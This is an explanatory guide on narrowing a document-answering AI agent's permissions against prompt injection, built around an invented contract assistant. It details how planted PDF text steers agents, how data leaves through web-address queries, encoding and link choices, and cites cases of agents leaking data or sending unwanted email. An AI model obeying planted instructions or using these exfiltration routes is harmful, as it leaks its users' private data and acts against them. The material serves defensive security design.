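# Limiting a document-answering AI assistant to the permissions its task needs

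## How text planted in a document can misuse an assistant's tools

A document-answering assistant is a language model that answers staff questions by searching and reading a collection of files. Many such assistants can also act beyond the files, for instance by opening web pages or sending email. This creates a security problem because a document can contain instructions, and the model may follow them no matter who wrote them. Developers have reduced this tendency through training but have not eliminated it. They can also narrow the assistant's permissions so that an outsider who manages to steer it gains very little. General web access deserves the closest scrutiny because software that can request any web address can also send data to it.

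An agent here is a language model that can call tools, read their results and decide its next step. A tool is a function the agent can call, such as one that reads a document or fetches a web page. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, describe an agent as a model that calls tools in a loop on a user's behalf. The agent's grant is the full list of tools, arguments (the values it passes to a tool) and data that it may use for one role or task.

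### The contract assistant

The following example is invented. A manufacturing company keeps 2,000 contracts in a document store and gives its staff an agent that answers questions about them. The agent has four tools:

- `search_documents` takes a few words and returns a list of matching contracts with short extracts.
- `read_document` takes a contract's number and returns the full text.
- `fetch_url` takes a web address and returns the page. The company added it so that staff could compare a contract with the terms on a supplier's website.
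- `send_email` takes a recipient, a subject and a message, and sends it.

Nothing restricts the address given to `fetch_url`, so the tool will request any web address the agent writes.

Suppose a buyer asks how much notice the company must give to end its packaging contract with a supplier named Norvale. A program around the model combines the company's standing instructions, a description of each tool and the buyer's question into one text and sends it to the model. The model outputs a short structured request to run `search_documents` with the words "Norvale packaging termination". The model has no connection to the document store, so the program runs the search and adds the results to the end of the text. The results list three contracts, one of them current. The model receives the whole text again and outputs a request to run `read_document` with the number of the current contract. The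 program adds all forty pages of the contract to the text. On the third pass, the model outputs the answer for the buyer, that clause 14 requires ninety days' written notice. The loop stops because this output contains no tool request.

The agent used two of its four tools. The other two stood ready throughout, though nothing in the question called for them.

### The supplier's PDF and the user's request

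Norvale's lawyers, not the company or the buyer, wrote most of the text that passed through the model in that exchange. Suppose that a different supplier, Calder, has sent a contract as a PDF containing a few lines addressed to any AI system that reads it, and that no one at the company has noticed them. Smith (2026), in *Mitigating The Risks Of Prompt Injection*, lists ways to hide such lines: white text on a white background, minute fonts, document metadata, images and invisible characters. When software extracts the text of a PDF for a language model, it usually discards colour and size, so a line that no human reader could see looks like any other clause.

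Litigants have already hidden instructions to AI in court documents. Smith describes a Connecticut case in which a man representing himself put white text in his filings, directing any AI reviewer to side with him. The court discovered it and withdrew his electronic filing privileges, though it said it did not use AI to review filings. In Brazil, lawyers put a similar instruction in a petition, and the court's system flagged and blocked it. Smith points out that the opposing solicitor is the person most likely to run a party's document through AI software. A company that loads its suppliers' contracts into an assistant faces much the same risk.

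Prompt injection is text planted in material the agent reads to make it act against its user's wishes. Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, explains that he coined the term by analogy with SQL injection, an old attack on databases. In SQL injection, an attacker types part of a database command into a web form field meant for a surname, and the database runs it. Programmers learned to prevent this by passing the command and the surname to the database separately, so the database can never interpret the surname as a command.

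Language models have no equivalent separation, which is the central point of *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). A model receives text as one sequence of tokens, or word fragments, and predicts the next one. The company's instructions, the buyer's question and Calder's hidden lines are all in that sequence. Developers can mark the document as data, train the model to give less weight to instructions inside it, or scan it for suspicious passages. David C grants that such measures make attacks harder, but he regards them as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that does not inherently have one.

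Training a model to ignore every instruction it finds in a document would not help, because agents often need to adjust their task in light of what they read, as Christodorescu and colleagues note. For example, an agent cannot use a tool without following the outside instructions in its documentation. If a clause in the contract store refers to Schedule B for the fees, a useful agent will read Schedule B. Christodorescu and colleagues distinguish such instructions from attacks by where they came from and how far they change the task. Both are hard to establish from the text alone, and a competent attacker will make the text look like routine business. OpenAI, in *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the kind of deception that fraudsters use on employees. Catching them with a filter is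 roughly the same problem as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

### How a web address carries data

An injected agent is one that is following planted instructions. Suppose an agent is following Calder's lines, which tell it to find out what a rival supplier charges. It can do this with `search_documents` and `read_document`. The results go back to the model and stay inside the company's systems, so Calder gains nothing without a way to get them out.

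`fetch_url` can send information out as well as bring it in. A web address begins with the name of a server, followed by a path that identifies a page and often a query, which is further text after a question mark. A weather site might put the name of a town in the query. To get the page, the software must send the path and query to the server, which ordinarily records each request in a log that whoever runs the site can read.

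The planted lines therefore only need to instruct the agent to request a page on a server that Calder controls, with the rival's price written into the address. The page doesn't have to exist, because the price will be in the server's log even if the server returns an error. Encrypting the connection doesn't help, since it only keeps eavesdroppers from reading the request, and Calder's server is the recipient. A price or an expiry date takes up a few dozen characters at most, and the agent can split anything longer across several requests. The buyer may still get a good answer to the original question and see no sign of these requests.

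Exfiltration is the security term for moving private data to someone who should not have it. The `send_email` tool could also do this, but more openly, because someone might notice the recipient. Willison warns that the possible routes are almost limitless, because any tool that can make a web request can carry data out, including one that loads an image or offers the user a link to click.

### Least privilege and the confused deputy

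Computer scientists had rules for containing this sort of damage long before language models. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* listed design principles that security engineers still use. One is least privilege, the rule that a program gets only the permissions its job requires. The paper's glossary also defines confinement, which means letting a borrowed program use data while preventing it from releasing that data. The company wants something close to this from its contract assistant, but does not have it because the assistant is allowed to use `fetch_url` and `send_email`.

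The quickest way to set up an assistant is to let it act with the full access rights of the employee using it. This usually violates least privilege, because those rights are far wider than any one question requires. At a conference in October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, said that agents should receive minimal privileges of their own instead of inheriting those of their users, according to MeriTalk's *Agencies Urge AI Agent Access Limits, Weigh Human Oversight* (2026).

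A second classic idea is that an outsider with no access can exploit an agent's excess permissions. *The Confused Deputy*, a 1988 paper by Norm Hardy, illustrates this with a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's customers could use a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run. The compiler kept usage statistics in a file in a system directory, so the engineers gave it permission to write to that directory, which also held the company's billing records. Customers could name a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one customer gave the name of the billing file. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

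The code that wrote the debugging output had been correct when its programmers wrote it. Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler having two sources of authority (its own permission to write in the system directory and the permissions of the customer who had started it) and no way to specify which one it was using for a given file. He called such a program a confused deputy.

An agent that follows injected text fits the description well. Calder has no right to read its rival's contract, but the agent may read all 2,000. Calder's text names the contract and the destination, just as the customer at Tymshare named the billing file, and the document store checks only whether the agent has access. Hardy's remedy fits less well. It was the capability, an unforgeable token that both identifies a file and authorises its holder to use it. The customer would have had to give the compiler a token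 for the output file, and a customer with no right to the billing records would have had no token for them. This works because a compiler has separate code for statistics and debugging output, so a programmer can give each a different authority. A language model processes the buyer's question and Calder's lines together in a single prediction, which is why David C calls it an "inherently confusable deputy". Unless software outside the model keeps the two sources apart, the dependable way to limit the damage is to give the agent less authority.

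*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, calls strict adherence to least privilege critical for agents. It describes a hypothetical procurement agent with broad access to financial systems, email and contract repositories. An attacker takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent to alter contracts and approve payments. The audit logs look normal because a trusted agent performed every action. Christodorescu and colleagues studied eleven attacks on real products and identified the security principles each had violated. Several violated least privilege, including a data leak from Microsoft Copilot.

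### Three conditions for data theft

According to Willison, an attacker can steal data through an agent that combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. The contract assistant has all three, because it can read the company's contracts, some of which contain text by outsiders, and it can fetch pages and send email. A single tool can provide all three. Willison's example is a connector for GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. The connector let an agent read public comments that anyone could post, read private code, and publish changes where outsiders could see them.

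Text planted in a document can make an agent steal data only if the agent has access to private data, reads text from outsiders, and has an outbound channel, meaning any route by which its output can reach an outsider. Removing any one of these prevents the theft, because the agent then has nothing worth stealing, never receives the instruction to steal, or cannot send the data out.

Of these elements, external communication is fairly easy for the contract assistant to give up, because most questions about contracts do not need it. The assistant has to read private contracts to do its job, and suppliers will keep writing contracts, so it will keep reading text from outsiders. The company could try to inspect every incoming file for hidden text, but it would then face the problem of detecting lies again. Vendors seem to have reached a similar conclusion. Willison lists more than a dozen products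 in which researchers demonstrated this kind of theft between 2023 and 2025, and says that the vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the route through which the data left. The company would therefore need to deal with `send_email` as well as `fetch_url`, and then look for less obvious routes, such as images and link previews in the answer itself.

Breaking Willison's chain does not prevent harms that don't involve stealing data. An injected agent with no outbound channel can still tell the buyer that the notice period is thirty days when it is ninety. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a test in which the company's automated attacker placed an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked the browser agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent found the email, followed its instructions and sent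 a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. An agent with permission only to save drafts could have written the letter but not sent it.

### Why designers assume that some injections will succeed

In the same article, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely ever to be fully 'solved'" and compared it to scams aimed at people. Two weeks earlier, David C had written for the NCSC that organisations should treat it as a residual risk that no product can remove, and that a language model may not be suitable for a system that cannot tolerate that risk. Prompt injection still headed the 2026 list of risks for language-model applications from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, but Coker (2026) notes in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* that there have been few incidents so far.

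Models have become much harder to fool. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios with its safeguards switched on. But a researcher soon reported an attack that got past similar safeguards in the company's coding agent (Willison, 2026, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*).

Even a very low failure rate offers limited protection when an attacker can keep trying. Christodorescu and colleagues observe that if a guard correctly refuses unauthorised access 99% of the time, attackers can exploit the other 1%. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Real attempts are not independent, and repeating a failed one may achieve nothing, so the figure is only an illustration. But Calder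 had to plant its lines only once to get repeated attempts, because the agent reads them again whenever a question from staff leads to that contract.

Designers therefore try to limit what a successful injection can do. David C's rule of thumb is to imagine the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. OpenAI wants the impact of manipulation to stay constrained "even if some attacks succeed", and compares the agent to a customer-service employee whose software caps the refunds they can give. Anthropic sets a hard boundary around its agents with isolated environments, file-system boundaries and controls on outgoing network traffic. Such boundaries can fail. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) mentions failures along network routes that Anthropic had deliberately left open, after which the company revised its designs.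 A missing tool is simpler to reason about. If the program around the contract assistant has no `fetch_url`, every request for it fails, whatever Calder wrote in the PDF.

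## Writing the list of what the assistant may do

The contract assistant has `fetch_url` because someone at the company thought of a use for it. People can think of a use for almost any tool, so a company that starts by reviewing its tools will keep most of them. To keep permissions narrow, the company instead lists the questions the assistant must answer, writes down the actions each one needs, and refuses everything else.

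Refusal has to be the default. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted access decisions to be based on permission rather than exclusion, so that a program can do only what someone has allowed. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026), which quotes them, observes that coding agents routinely reverse this default by inheriting the operator's access to files, credentials and the network when they are installed. Refusing by default also makes the company's mistakes easier to notice, because a buyer who is wrongly refused gets an error message and complains, while access that the company forgot to forbid can go unnoticed for years.

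### From a job description to a list of actions

"Answers staff questions about contracts" is too loose to turn into permissions. Suppose the company collects a month of the questions that buyers have sent to its legal department, and finds five kinds:

- How much notice must we give, and when does the contract end? The agent must search the store and read one contract.
- What price or payment terms did we agree? This takes the same two actions.
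- Which contracts contain a certain clause, or end before a certain date? The agent must search and perhaps read several contracts.
- Does our contract match the terms now on the supplier's website? The agent must read one contract and one page of that supplier's site.
- Can you send this answer to a colleague? The agent must also send an email.

Each entry names an action and the thing it acts on. "Web access" would be too broad for the website question, which needs only one page from one supplier. OpenFGA's *Task-Based Authorization*, a guide to an open-source permissions system, gives a similar example of an agent that should have permission to create a ticket in project X but not in every project.

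The company now has to decide whether the assistant may open websites and send email. It finds that buyers seldom ask for either, and that they can open the supplier's page in a browser or paste the answer into an email themselves. It therefore allows the assistant only to search and read. A legal department that checked website terms every day might also let its assistant open websites, but it would still need a tool much narrower than `fetch_url`.

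When two tools can do the same job, only the weaker one belongs on the list. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues point out in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) that an agent can pick a more powerful tool than it needs from those it may use. If the document store also offered a bulk export of all 2,000 contracts, the company should leave it off the list, even though the export would contain every answer.

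### Levels at which a grant can be narrowed

Writing the list involves more than choosing tools. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a survey by Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), distinguishes five levels at which designers can apply least privilege. One is the authority passed to a sub-agent, another agent that does part of the task.

| Level | Contract assistant now | After narrowing |
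|---|---|---|
| Tools visible | All four tools | `search_documents` and `read_document` |
| Calls allowed at this step | Any tool, any number of times | Search and read, until the agent has opened 20 contracts for one question; then search only |
| Arguments | Any contract number, web address or email recipient | Only the number of a contract that the asking employee may open |
| Data returned | The full text of a contract | The text without bank details, which none of the listed questions needs |
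| Authority passed to a sub-agent | Everything the assistant has | The text of one contract, and no tools |

Removing tools makes the biggest difference here. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) notes that a high-risk tool only has to be visible for an injected instruction or a single mistake to invoke it. But the remaining tools can do as much as before, so Surapani and colleagues count a shorter tool list as only a partial control. Without limits on its arguments, `read_document` would still open any of the 2,000 contracts for anyone who asked.

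Limiting which tools an agent can use at each step matters most when one of them is dangerous and needed only briefly. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) describes an agent that totals costs with a calculator and then emails the result. It should have no access to the email tool while it is calculating, so that text planted in the figures cannot make it send a message. The contract assistant's two remaining tools can only read, so their order matters little. A cap on the number of contracts it can read per question is more useful, because it stops an agent following injected instructions from reading the whole store to answer one question.

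The cap is also a crude response to a problem that no rule about single calls can solve. An agent can combine facts from several permitted reads into something that nobody meant to disclose. For example, 200 contracts might together reveal the company's whole purchasing strategy, even if each reveals only one price. Surapani and colleagues name limits on this kind of accumulation as one of the main unresolved gaps in the field. A cap of 20 reduces how much an agent can combine but doesn't restrict which 20 contracts it reads.

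Sub-agents need their own limits because a single policy for a whole task cannot give two agents different authority, as *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) notes. If the assistant hands Calder's contract to a second model for a summary, that model will read the planted lines. If it has only the contract and no tools, it can write a misleading summary or copy the lines into it, but it cannot look up a rival's price.

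### One grant for the role or a new one for each question

A fixed grant gives the assistant the same permissions for every question, while a per-request grant gives it new permissions for each question and withdraws them afterwards. In OpenFGA, a per-request grant can also have an expiry time, a limit on the number of turns, and a restriction to one agent.

A fixed set of permissions must cover everything the role might need, so it includes more than most questions require. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, measured this excess using 600 tasks written for an imaginary company with six departments. Each task had a label giving the minimum permissions it needed, from a list of 15. Noyan weighted each permission from 1 to 3 by risk and used an agent with all 15 as the baseline. Restricting agents to their department's permissions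 removed 27.9% of the weighted total. Adding a classifier, a small language model that read each task and predicted which permissions it needed, raised the reduction to 84.4%.

The narrower grants also blocked legitimate work. On 100 test tasks, at a typical setting, the classifier withheld at least one necessary permission in 21% of cases and granted at least one unnecessary permission in 23%. The corresponding rates for Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger general-purpose model, were 11% and 42%. Noyan had decided in advance that a usable system must withhold necessary permissions in fewer than 10% of tasks and have a precision (roughly, the share of granted permissions that the tasks needed) of at least 0.90. Neither model met both conditions at any setting. The 84.4% also includes permissions that the classifier removed by mistake, so it overstates the useful reduction.

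A company gains more from per-request grants when the role is more varied. Noyan's departments did many kinds of work, but nearly every contract question needs the same two tools, so choosing tools for each request would achieve almost nothing. Choosing documents for each request could achieve more. A buyer who asks when the Calder contract ends needs only Calder's contracts, and if the grant covered only those, Calder's planted lines could not make the assistant retrieve the rival's price. But a question about all packaging contracts that end before June can't be limited to one supplier's contracts.

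Del Rosario and colleagues recommend combining the two kinds of grant, so that the role sets a lasting outer limit and each step gets only the tool it needs within that limit. A mistake in a per-request grant then cannot give the agent more than its role allows.

### Who writes the grant, and what goes wrong

With fixed grants, a developer decides which tools exist and what arguments they accept, and an administrator decides what each role may do with them. They can discuss and test the grants before anyone uses them. In practice, such grants tend to be far too generous. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites an analysis of cloud systems in which accounts used only 1% of their permissions, and a study of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub that found 99.8% of them over-privileged. Excess permissions persist because their holders rarely use them, so nobody notices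 them. Detailed policies take effort to write, and *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) warns that errors in them can create a security hole or break a function.

Nobody can write a new grant by hand for every question, so a language model or classifier usually writes per-request grants. This is difficult when a request is vague. "Sort out the Norvale renewal" might mean finding the renewal date, drafting a notice or writing to the supplier. Surapani and colleagues observe that such a request expresses a goal without stating which operations, documents and recipients it covers. The model therefore has to guess. Too narrow a guess causes a false denial, which is a refusal of something the task needed, while too broad a guess gives an attacker authority that the buyer never meant to give. It would be safer for the assistant to start with permission only to read and ask the buyer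 what else the request involves.

Models can choose overly broad permissions even when the task is clear. In *MiniScope*, Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025) gave five language models a list of planned calls and the documentation for each service's permissions, and asked for the smallest sufficient set. Depending on the model and the complexity of the task, the chosen permissions allowed on average 1.03 to 2.19 times as many functions as necessary. GPT-5 did best, at 1.03 to 1.12 times. Newer models may do better, but no attacker was trying to mislead the models in this test, and Noyan warns that a classifier will over-grant if an attacker has influenced the task description.

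The model should therefore write the grant from the employee's question before the agent opens any documents. This precaution can fail if a buyer pastes part of Calder's contract into the question, because the pasted text may include the planted lines.

Asking the employee to approve each call is an unreliable remedy. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) argues that people cannot realistically check a stream of low-level calls, so they turn on automatic approval.

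### How four research systems derive a grant

Researchers have automated parts of this work. Their systems differ most in how narrowly they can define a permission, from a bundle of related functions to a single call with fixed arguments.

MiniScope, a system built by Zhu and colleagues, works with the bundles. In OAuth, the standard for letting one online service use a person's account at another, each bundle is called a scope. MiniScope's inputs are the services' published lists of what each scope permits and the calls the agent plans to make. Scopes overlap, so several combinations may cover the same plan. MiniScope gives each scope *v* a weight *w_v*, equal to the number of functions it permits, and a variable *x_v*, which is 1 if the scope is chosen and 0 if not. It then minimises the sum of *w_v* × *x_v*, on the condition that each planned call is covered by at least one chosen scope.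 The calculation doesn't use a language model. The user can approve the resulting scopes once, for the session or permanently, or refuse them.

MiniScope relies on the user's decisions and on services behaving as documented, but not on the agent's plan. If planted text adds a deletion to the plan, the calculation produces a request for a deletion scope, which the user can refuse. But once a buyer has approved reading from the document store, MiniScope does not stop an agent following planted text from reading a different contract. Zhu and colleagues also used the calculation to check commercial products and found six connectors with excessive permissions. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested access to 50 functions when the actions it offered needed only 32, and the extra access allowed it to modify and delete emails.

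*Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) shows that two permissions can each be minimal and sufficient for a task although neither contains the other. For example, the assistant could find the end date of the Norvale contract with permission to read either that whole contract or only the end dates of all 2,000 contracts. Counting the functions each permission allows does not show which exposes less data, so someone who knows how sensitive the data is has to decide.

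*AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026) narrows the set of tools available to an agent at each step. Before deployment, it reads the agent's code to find possible tools, runs the agent to confirm that they exist, and labels each one low or high risk. While the agent is working, AgenTRIM checks the tool calls the agent proposes. If they are all low risk, every low-risk tool stays available. If they are all high risk, only the proposed tools stay available. If they are mixed, AgenTRIM holds back the high-risk calls until a later step. A language model then judges each high-risk call from a short summary of the task's progress.

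This design depends on the labels and the judge being right. The summary draws partly on what the tools returned, so planted text may still reach the judge indirectly. The labels are a bigger concern for the contract assistant. By default, AgenTRIM treats tools that make lasting changes as high risk and tools that only retrieve information as low risk. `fetch_url` looks like a retrieval tool, so it would probably stay available throughout, and the judge would never examine the addresses it requests. The company would have to label it high risk by hand.

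*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) can also restrict a tool's arguments. A language model reads the user's task and the list of tools, then writes rules that allow or forbid calls based on the tool's name and arguments. Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. For the question about Calder's end date, the initial policy might allow `search_documents` and `read_document`. Once the search has found the right contract, the model could narrow the `read_document` rule to that contract's number.

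Such updates are risky because the model proposing them may have just read planted text. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticised Progent, warning that hostile tool results could lead to an update that loosens the policy. The current version of Progent compares the old and new policies with a solver, a program that settles questions of formal logic. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, an update to P′ takes effect automatically only when A(P′) ⊆ A(P), meaning that P′ allows no call that P did not. Any update that allows a new call needs approval. If Calder's lines lead the model to propose adding `fetch_url`, the solver will flag the addition regardless of the model's justification.

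Shi and colleagues report that only 6% of updates needed approval on AgentDojo, a standard set of test tasks. Their guarantee depends on the approver's decisions, and an organisation can configure Progent to approve every expansion. Progent also assumes that the user's original request is honest. It does not cover attacks that stay within the permitted calls, or false statements in the agent's answer. An organisation can add fixed rules. Progent applies these first, and model-written rules cannot override them.

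PAuth, Sharma and colleagues' system, authorises individual calls with exact arguments. The user signs the text of the task, and each service involved receives a copy. A language model at each service translates the task into simple code, and ordinary software uses that code to work out which call the service should expect. If the task is to pay a quarter of a Citi credit card balance from a Chase account, Chase expects a payment of exactly that amount to Citi. When Citi reports a balance of $400, it signs the figure so that the agent cannot alter it. Chase then accepts a payment of $100, but asks the user about a payment of $101 or one to a different recipient.

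PAuth does not trust the agent at all, but it relies on the user to review the task, on each service to report its own data truthfully, and on each service's model to translate the task correctly. It also assumes that the task is unambiguous, and Surapani and colleagues object that real tasks may not be. PAuth suits payments better than contract questions, because which contract the assistant should read usually depends on a model's judgement of the search results. PAuth cannot predict that judgement, so it would ask the buyer to confirm. A buyer could avoid this by giving the contract number in the question.

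The contract assistant has only two reading tools, so a person can write its rules in a few lines without any of this machinery. If the company later gave it tools that write or send, Progent's combination of fixed outer rules and narrower rules for each task would be a sensible design to follow.

### Searching with the asking employee's permissions

The list must also specify which documents the assistant may read for each employee. In *The Perils of Agency* (2026), a study of people who build agents, only nine of the 35 participants described controlling both the data and the tools their agents could use.

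Suppose a packaging buyer is allowed to open 140 of the 2,000 contracts. If the assistant searches with its own account, which can read everything, the buyer could ask about a confidential legal settlement and get an answer from a document they aren't allowed to open. The assistant would then be a confused deputy, even without a planted instruction.

Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* describes guidance by Gee Rittenhouse of Amazon Web Services and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. They advise applying the user's permissions when the search runs and filtering the results before any text reaches the model. Telling the model to withhold what the user isn't allowed to see is not enough, because someone can get the model to ignore that instruction. The filter has to cover the search results as well as the full documents,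 since even a title or a short extract can reveal a secret.

The employee's identity must come from the login session. If `search_documents` took the employee's name as an argument, instructions planted in a document could get the agent to enter the finance director's name instead. The program around the model should attach the identity where the model cannot change it. AWS's *Secure agent tool usage* likewise recommends including the original user's details with every tool call.

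The assistant may do something only if its own permissions and the employee's both allow it. For example, a contracts manager may be able to edit and delete contracts, but an assistant with read-only access can only read them, even when acting for her.

User-scoped search limits what Calder can reach but doesn't eliminate the risk. A buyer who deals with both Calder and its rival may be allowed to open both contracts, so an injected agent acting for that buyer can read both too. The risk is greatest when a senior lawyer with access to everything asks a question that leads to Calder's PDF. Noyan notes that an attacker can wait for a highly privileged user.

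### The finished grant

The permissions the company's policy gives the assistant vary only with the employee's own document permissions. The policy also adds end dates to the search results, so the assistant can list expiring contracts without opening each one. Software outside the model checks every call against the policy.

```
ROLE         Contract assistant
PURPOSE      Answer staff questions about contracts in the document store
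ACTS FOR     The employee logged in to this session

ALLOW        search_documents
  Searches   only contracts that this employee may open
  Returns    up to 50 results, each with the contract number,
             supplier, end date and a short extract

ALLOW        read_document
  Accepts    the number of a contract that this employee may open
  Limit      20 contracts for one question
  Returns    the text of the contract, without bank details

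SUB-AGENTS   May receive the text of one contract
             May not call any tool

REFUSE       Everything else, including fetch_url and send_email

CHANGES      Only the contracts administrator may change this policy
             No language model may change it
```

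## One planted instruction under four sets of permissions

The company's new policy removes several permissions from the contract assistant at once. Removing them one at a time shows how useful each was to an attacker.

Suppose a buyer asks how much notice the company must give to end its contract with Calder. The correct answer is ninety days. The assistant searches and finds Calder's PDF, where planted lines tell it to do four things: send Calder a rival's price, email other suppliers in the company's name, say that the notice period is thirty days, and leave something behind that will steer it in later sessions. A buyer who believes the false answer may wait too long to give notice, and the contract will then renew for another year.

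A well-trained model might ignore all of this. To isolate the effect of the permissions, assume that the agent attempts everything in the planted lines. Assume also that it keeps no memory between sessions and cannot change the document store. The four grants are:

- Grant A has all four tools, and the agent may read any of the 2,000 contracts.
- Grant B is Grant A without `send_email`.
- Grant C is Grant B without `fetch_url`.
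- Grant D is Grant C with two further limits. The agent may read only the contracts relevant to the question, and the buyer's screen shows the answer as plain text, without remote images or live links.

The company's policy falls between C and D. It gives the assistant no outbound tools and lets it read only contracts the employee is allowed to open, but it doesn't cover how the answer appears on screen.

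| Grant | Steal data | Send messages | Mislead the buyer | Affect later sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes, by email or web request | Yes, to anyone | Yes | Yes, if an email carries the planted text to another agent |
| B | Yes, by web request | No email, but the agent can submit some web forms | Yes | Possibly, if a web form or a saved answer feeds another agent |
| C | Not with a tool, but possibly through the displayed answer | Not with a tool | Yes | Possibly, if someone saves the answer where an agent will read it |
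| D | Only if a person passes the answer on | No | Yes | Same as C |

The last column excludes later questions that make the agent reread Calder's PDF, which can steer it again under every grant. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, notes that text planted in a document normally loses its effect when the session ends, unless something copies it into memory, a configuration file, an output or another agent.

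### Grant A: email to anyone

Under Grant A, the agent looks up the rival's contract and emails the price to Calder. An email can also do harm without containing a secret, because it comes from the company's own account. For example, the agent could tell Norvale that the company is ending its contract.

An email from the contract assistant can also spread the planted text. If a colleague uses an AI system to summarise their inbox, the email could steer that system too. Matsuoka describes an experiment called Morris-II, in which a planted email led assistants to copy its instructions into the messages they wrote. In one configuration, about one in five generated messages compromised another assistant.

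Keeping `send_email` but allowing only staff addresses may not be enough. Willison (2026) describes how Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email its own user without asking for approval. Those emails could include images from outside servers, and when the user opened an email, the request for the image could carry private data to an attacker. Buyers seldom need the assistant to send email, so removing the tool is less trouble for the company than making it safe.

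### Grant B: web requests without email

Removing `send_email` stops the messages to other suppliers, but the assistant can still leak the rival's price to Calder through `fetch_url`. *Takedown* (2025), a study of attacks on coding agents, found that one agent would fetch web pages without asking its user. That alone let an attacker extract anything in the agent's context, the text the model has received so far.

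*Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this kind of theft succeeds. The paper tested an agent built on a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5 7B, with secret data in its context. When asked to summarise a web page containing planted instructions, the agent sent the secret out in about 89% of 480 runs. Stronger models would probably resist these simple attacks more often. But checks on the agent's answers missed 95% of the successful attacks, and a stronger model would not fix that weakness, because the answer can be harmless even when an earlier request leaked the secret.

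`fetch_url` also lets Calder adapt its attack. The fetched page enters the model's context, so Calder's server can reply with new instructions based on the data it has just received. Matsuoka recounts an experiment, using models deliberately trained to leak data, in which the attacker's server replied with cues to gather more data. If the assistant can't fetch pages, Calder has to write all its instructions in advance, knowing little about what the store contains.

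A page request can sometimes submit information as well as retrieve it. Willison describes an attack on Superhuman, an email application, in which a planted email made the AI put the contents of dozens of other emails into an attacker's Google Form. The form stored data that arrived in an ordinary page request. If the agent submits a form that feeds another AI system, inside or outside the company, the planted text can reach that system too.

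### How much data the requests can carry

The amount of data that an agent can put in web addresses is the number of requests, multiplied by the characters available in each address and the bits each character carries. With five requests of 2,000 characters at 6 bits per character:

5 × 2,000 × 6 = 60,000 bits = 7,500 bytes

The calculation rests on these assumptions:

- The agent makes five requests while answering one question. Grant B sets no limit, so a patient attacker could get more.
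- Each address has room for 2,000 characters of data after the server's name. Many servers accept longer addresses.
- The agent writes the data using 64 characters that are safe in a web address: 26 capital letters, 26 small letters, ten digits, a hyphen and an underscore. Choosing one of 64 characters conveys log₂ 64 = 6 bits. Programmers call this encoding Base64url, and the models in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) used it to send stolen data.
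- The agent makes no encoding mistakes, and Calder's server receives and records every address in full.

At one byte per letter, 7,500 bytes hold about 1,200 words of English, or 250 suppliers' names and prices if each pair takes 30 bytes. The agent would have more trouble reading 250 contracts than sending the prices it found.

Some real tools accept only much shorter addresses. In 2025, Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* rejected any address over 250 characters. Five addresses of that length could carry at most 7,500 bits, or about 940 bytes, and somewhat less after allowing for the server's name, but that is still enough for about 30 prices. Limiting each request is a weak defence because a secret can be split among several. When Lan and colleagues did this, the amount leaked in a single request fell by 73%, and the attack got past simple filters for sensitive data.

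The calculation counts only text written into the address, but *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Liang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates that the choice of address also carries information. If an attacker's page offers *k* links, the agent's choice among them can reveal up to log₂ *k* bits. In a test with four links, the attacker correctly inferred the agent's private information in 93.8% of the trials that produced a request. At two bits per request, moving 60,000 bits would take 30,000 requests, but Calder might need only one bit, such as whether its rival charges less.

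Anthropic's fetch tool refuses addresses the model has composed, which blocks the direct method. Ayush Paul, a researcher whose work Willison describes, got around this with a site that offered a link for each letter of the alphabet. Claude spelled out its user's name, home city and employer by following these links. Anthropic then stopped the tool from following links it found in fetched pages. The company's `fetch_url` has neither restriction, so Calder doesn't need this slower method.

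### The Notion 3.0 case

Notion, a service where companies keep documents and databases, released AI agents in September 2025 with much the same weakness as Grant B. Abi Raghuram of CodeIntegrity, a security company, reported almost immediately that a planted PDF could make an agent send out private data.

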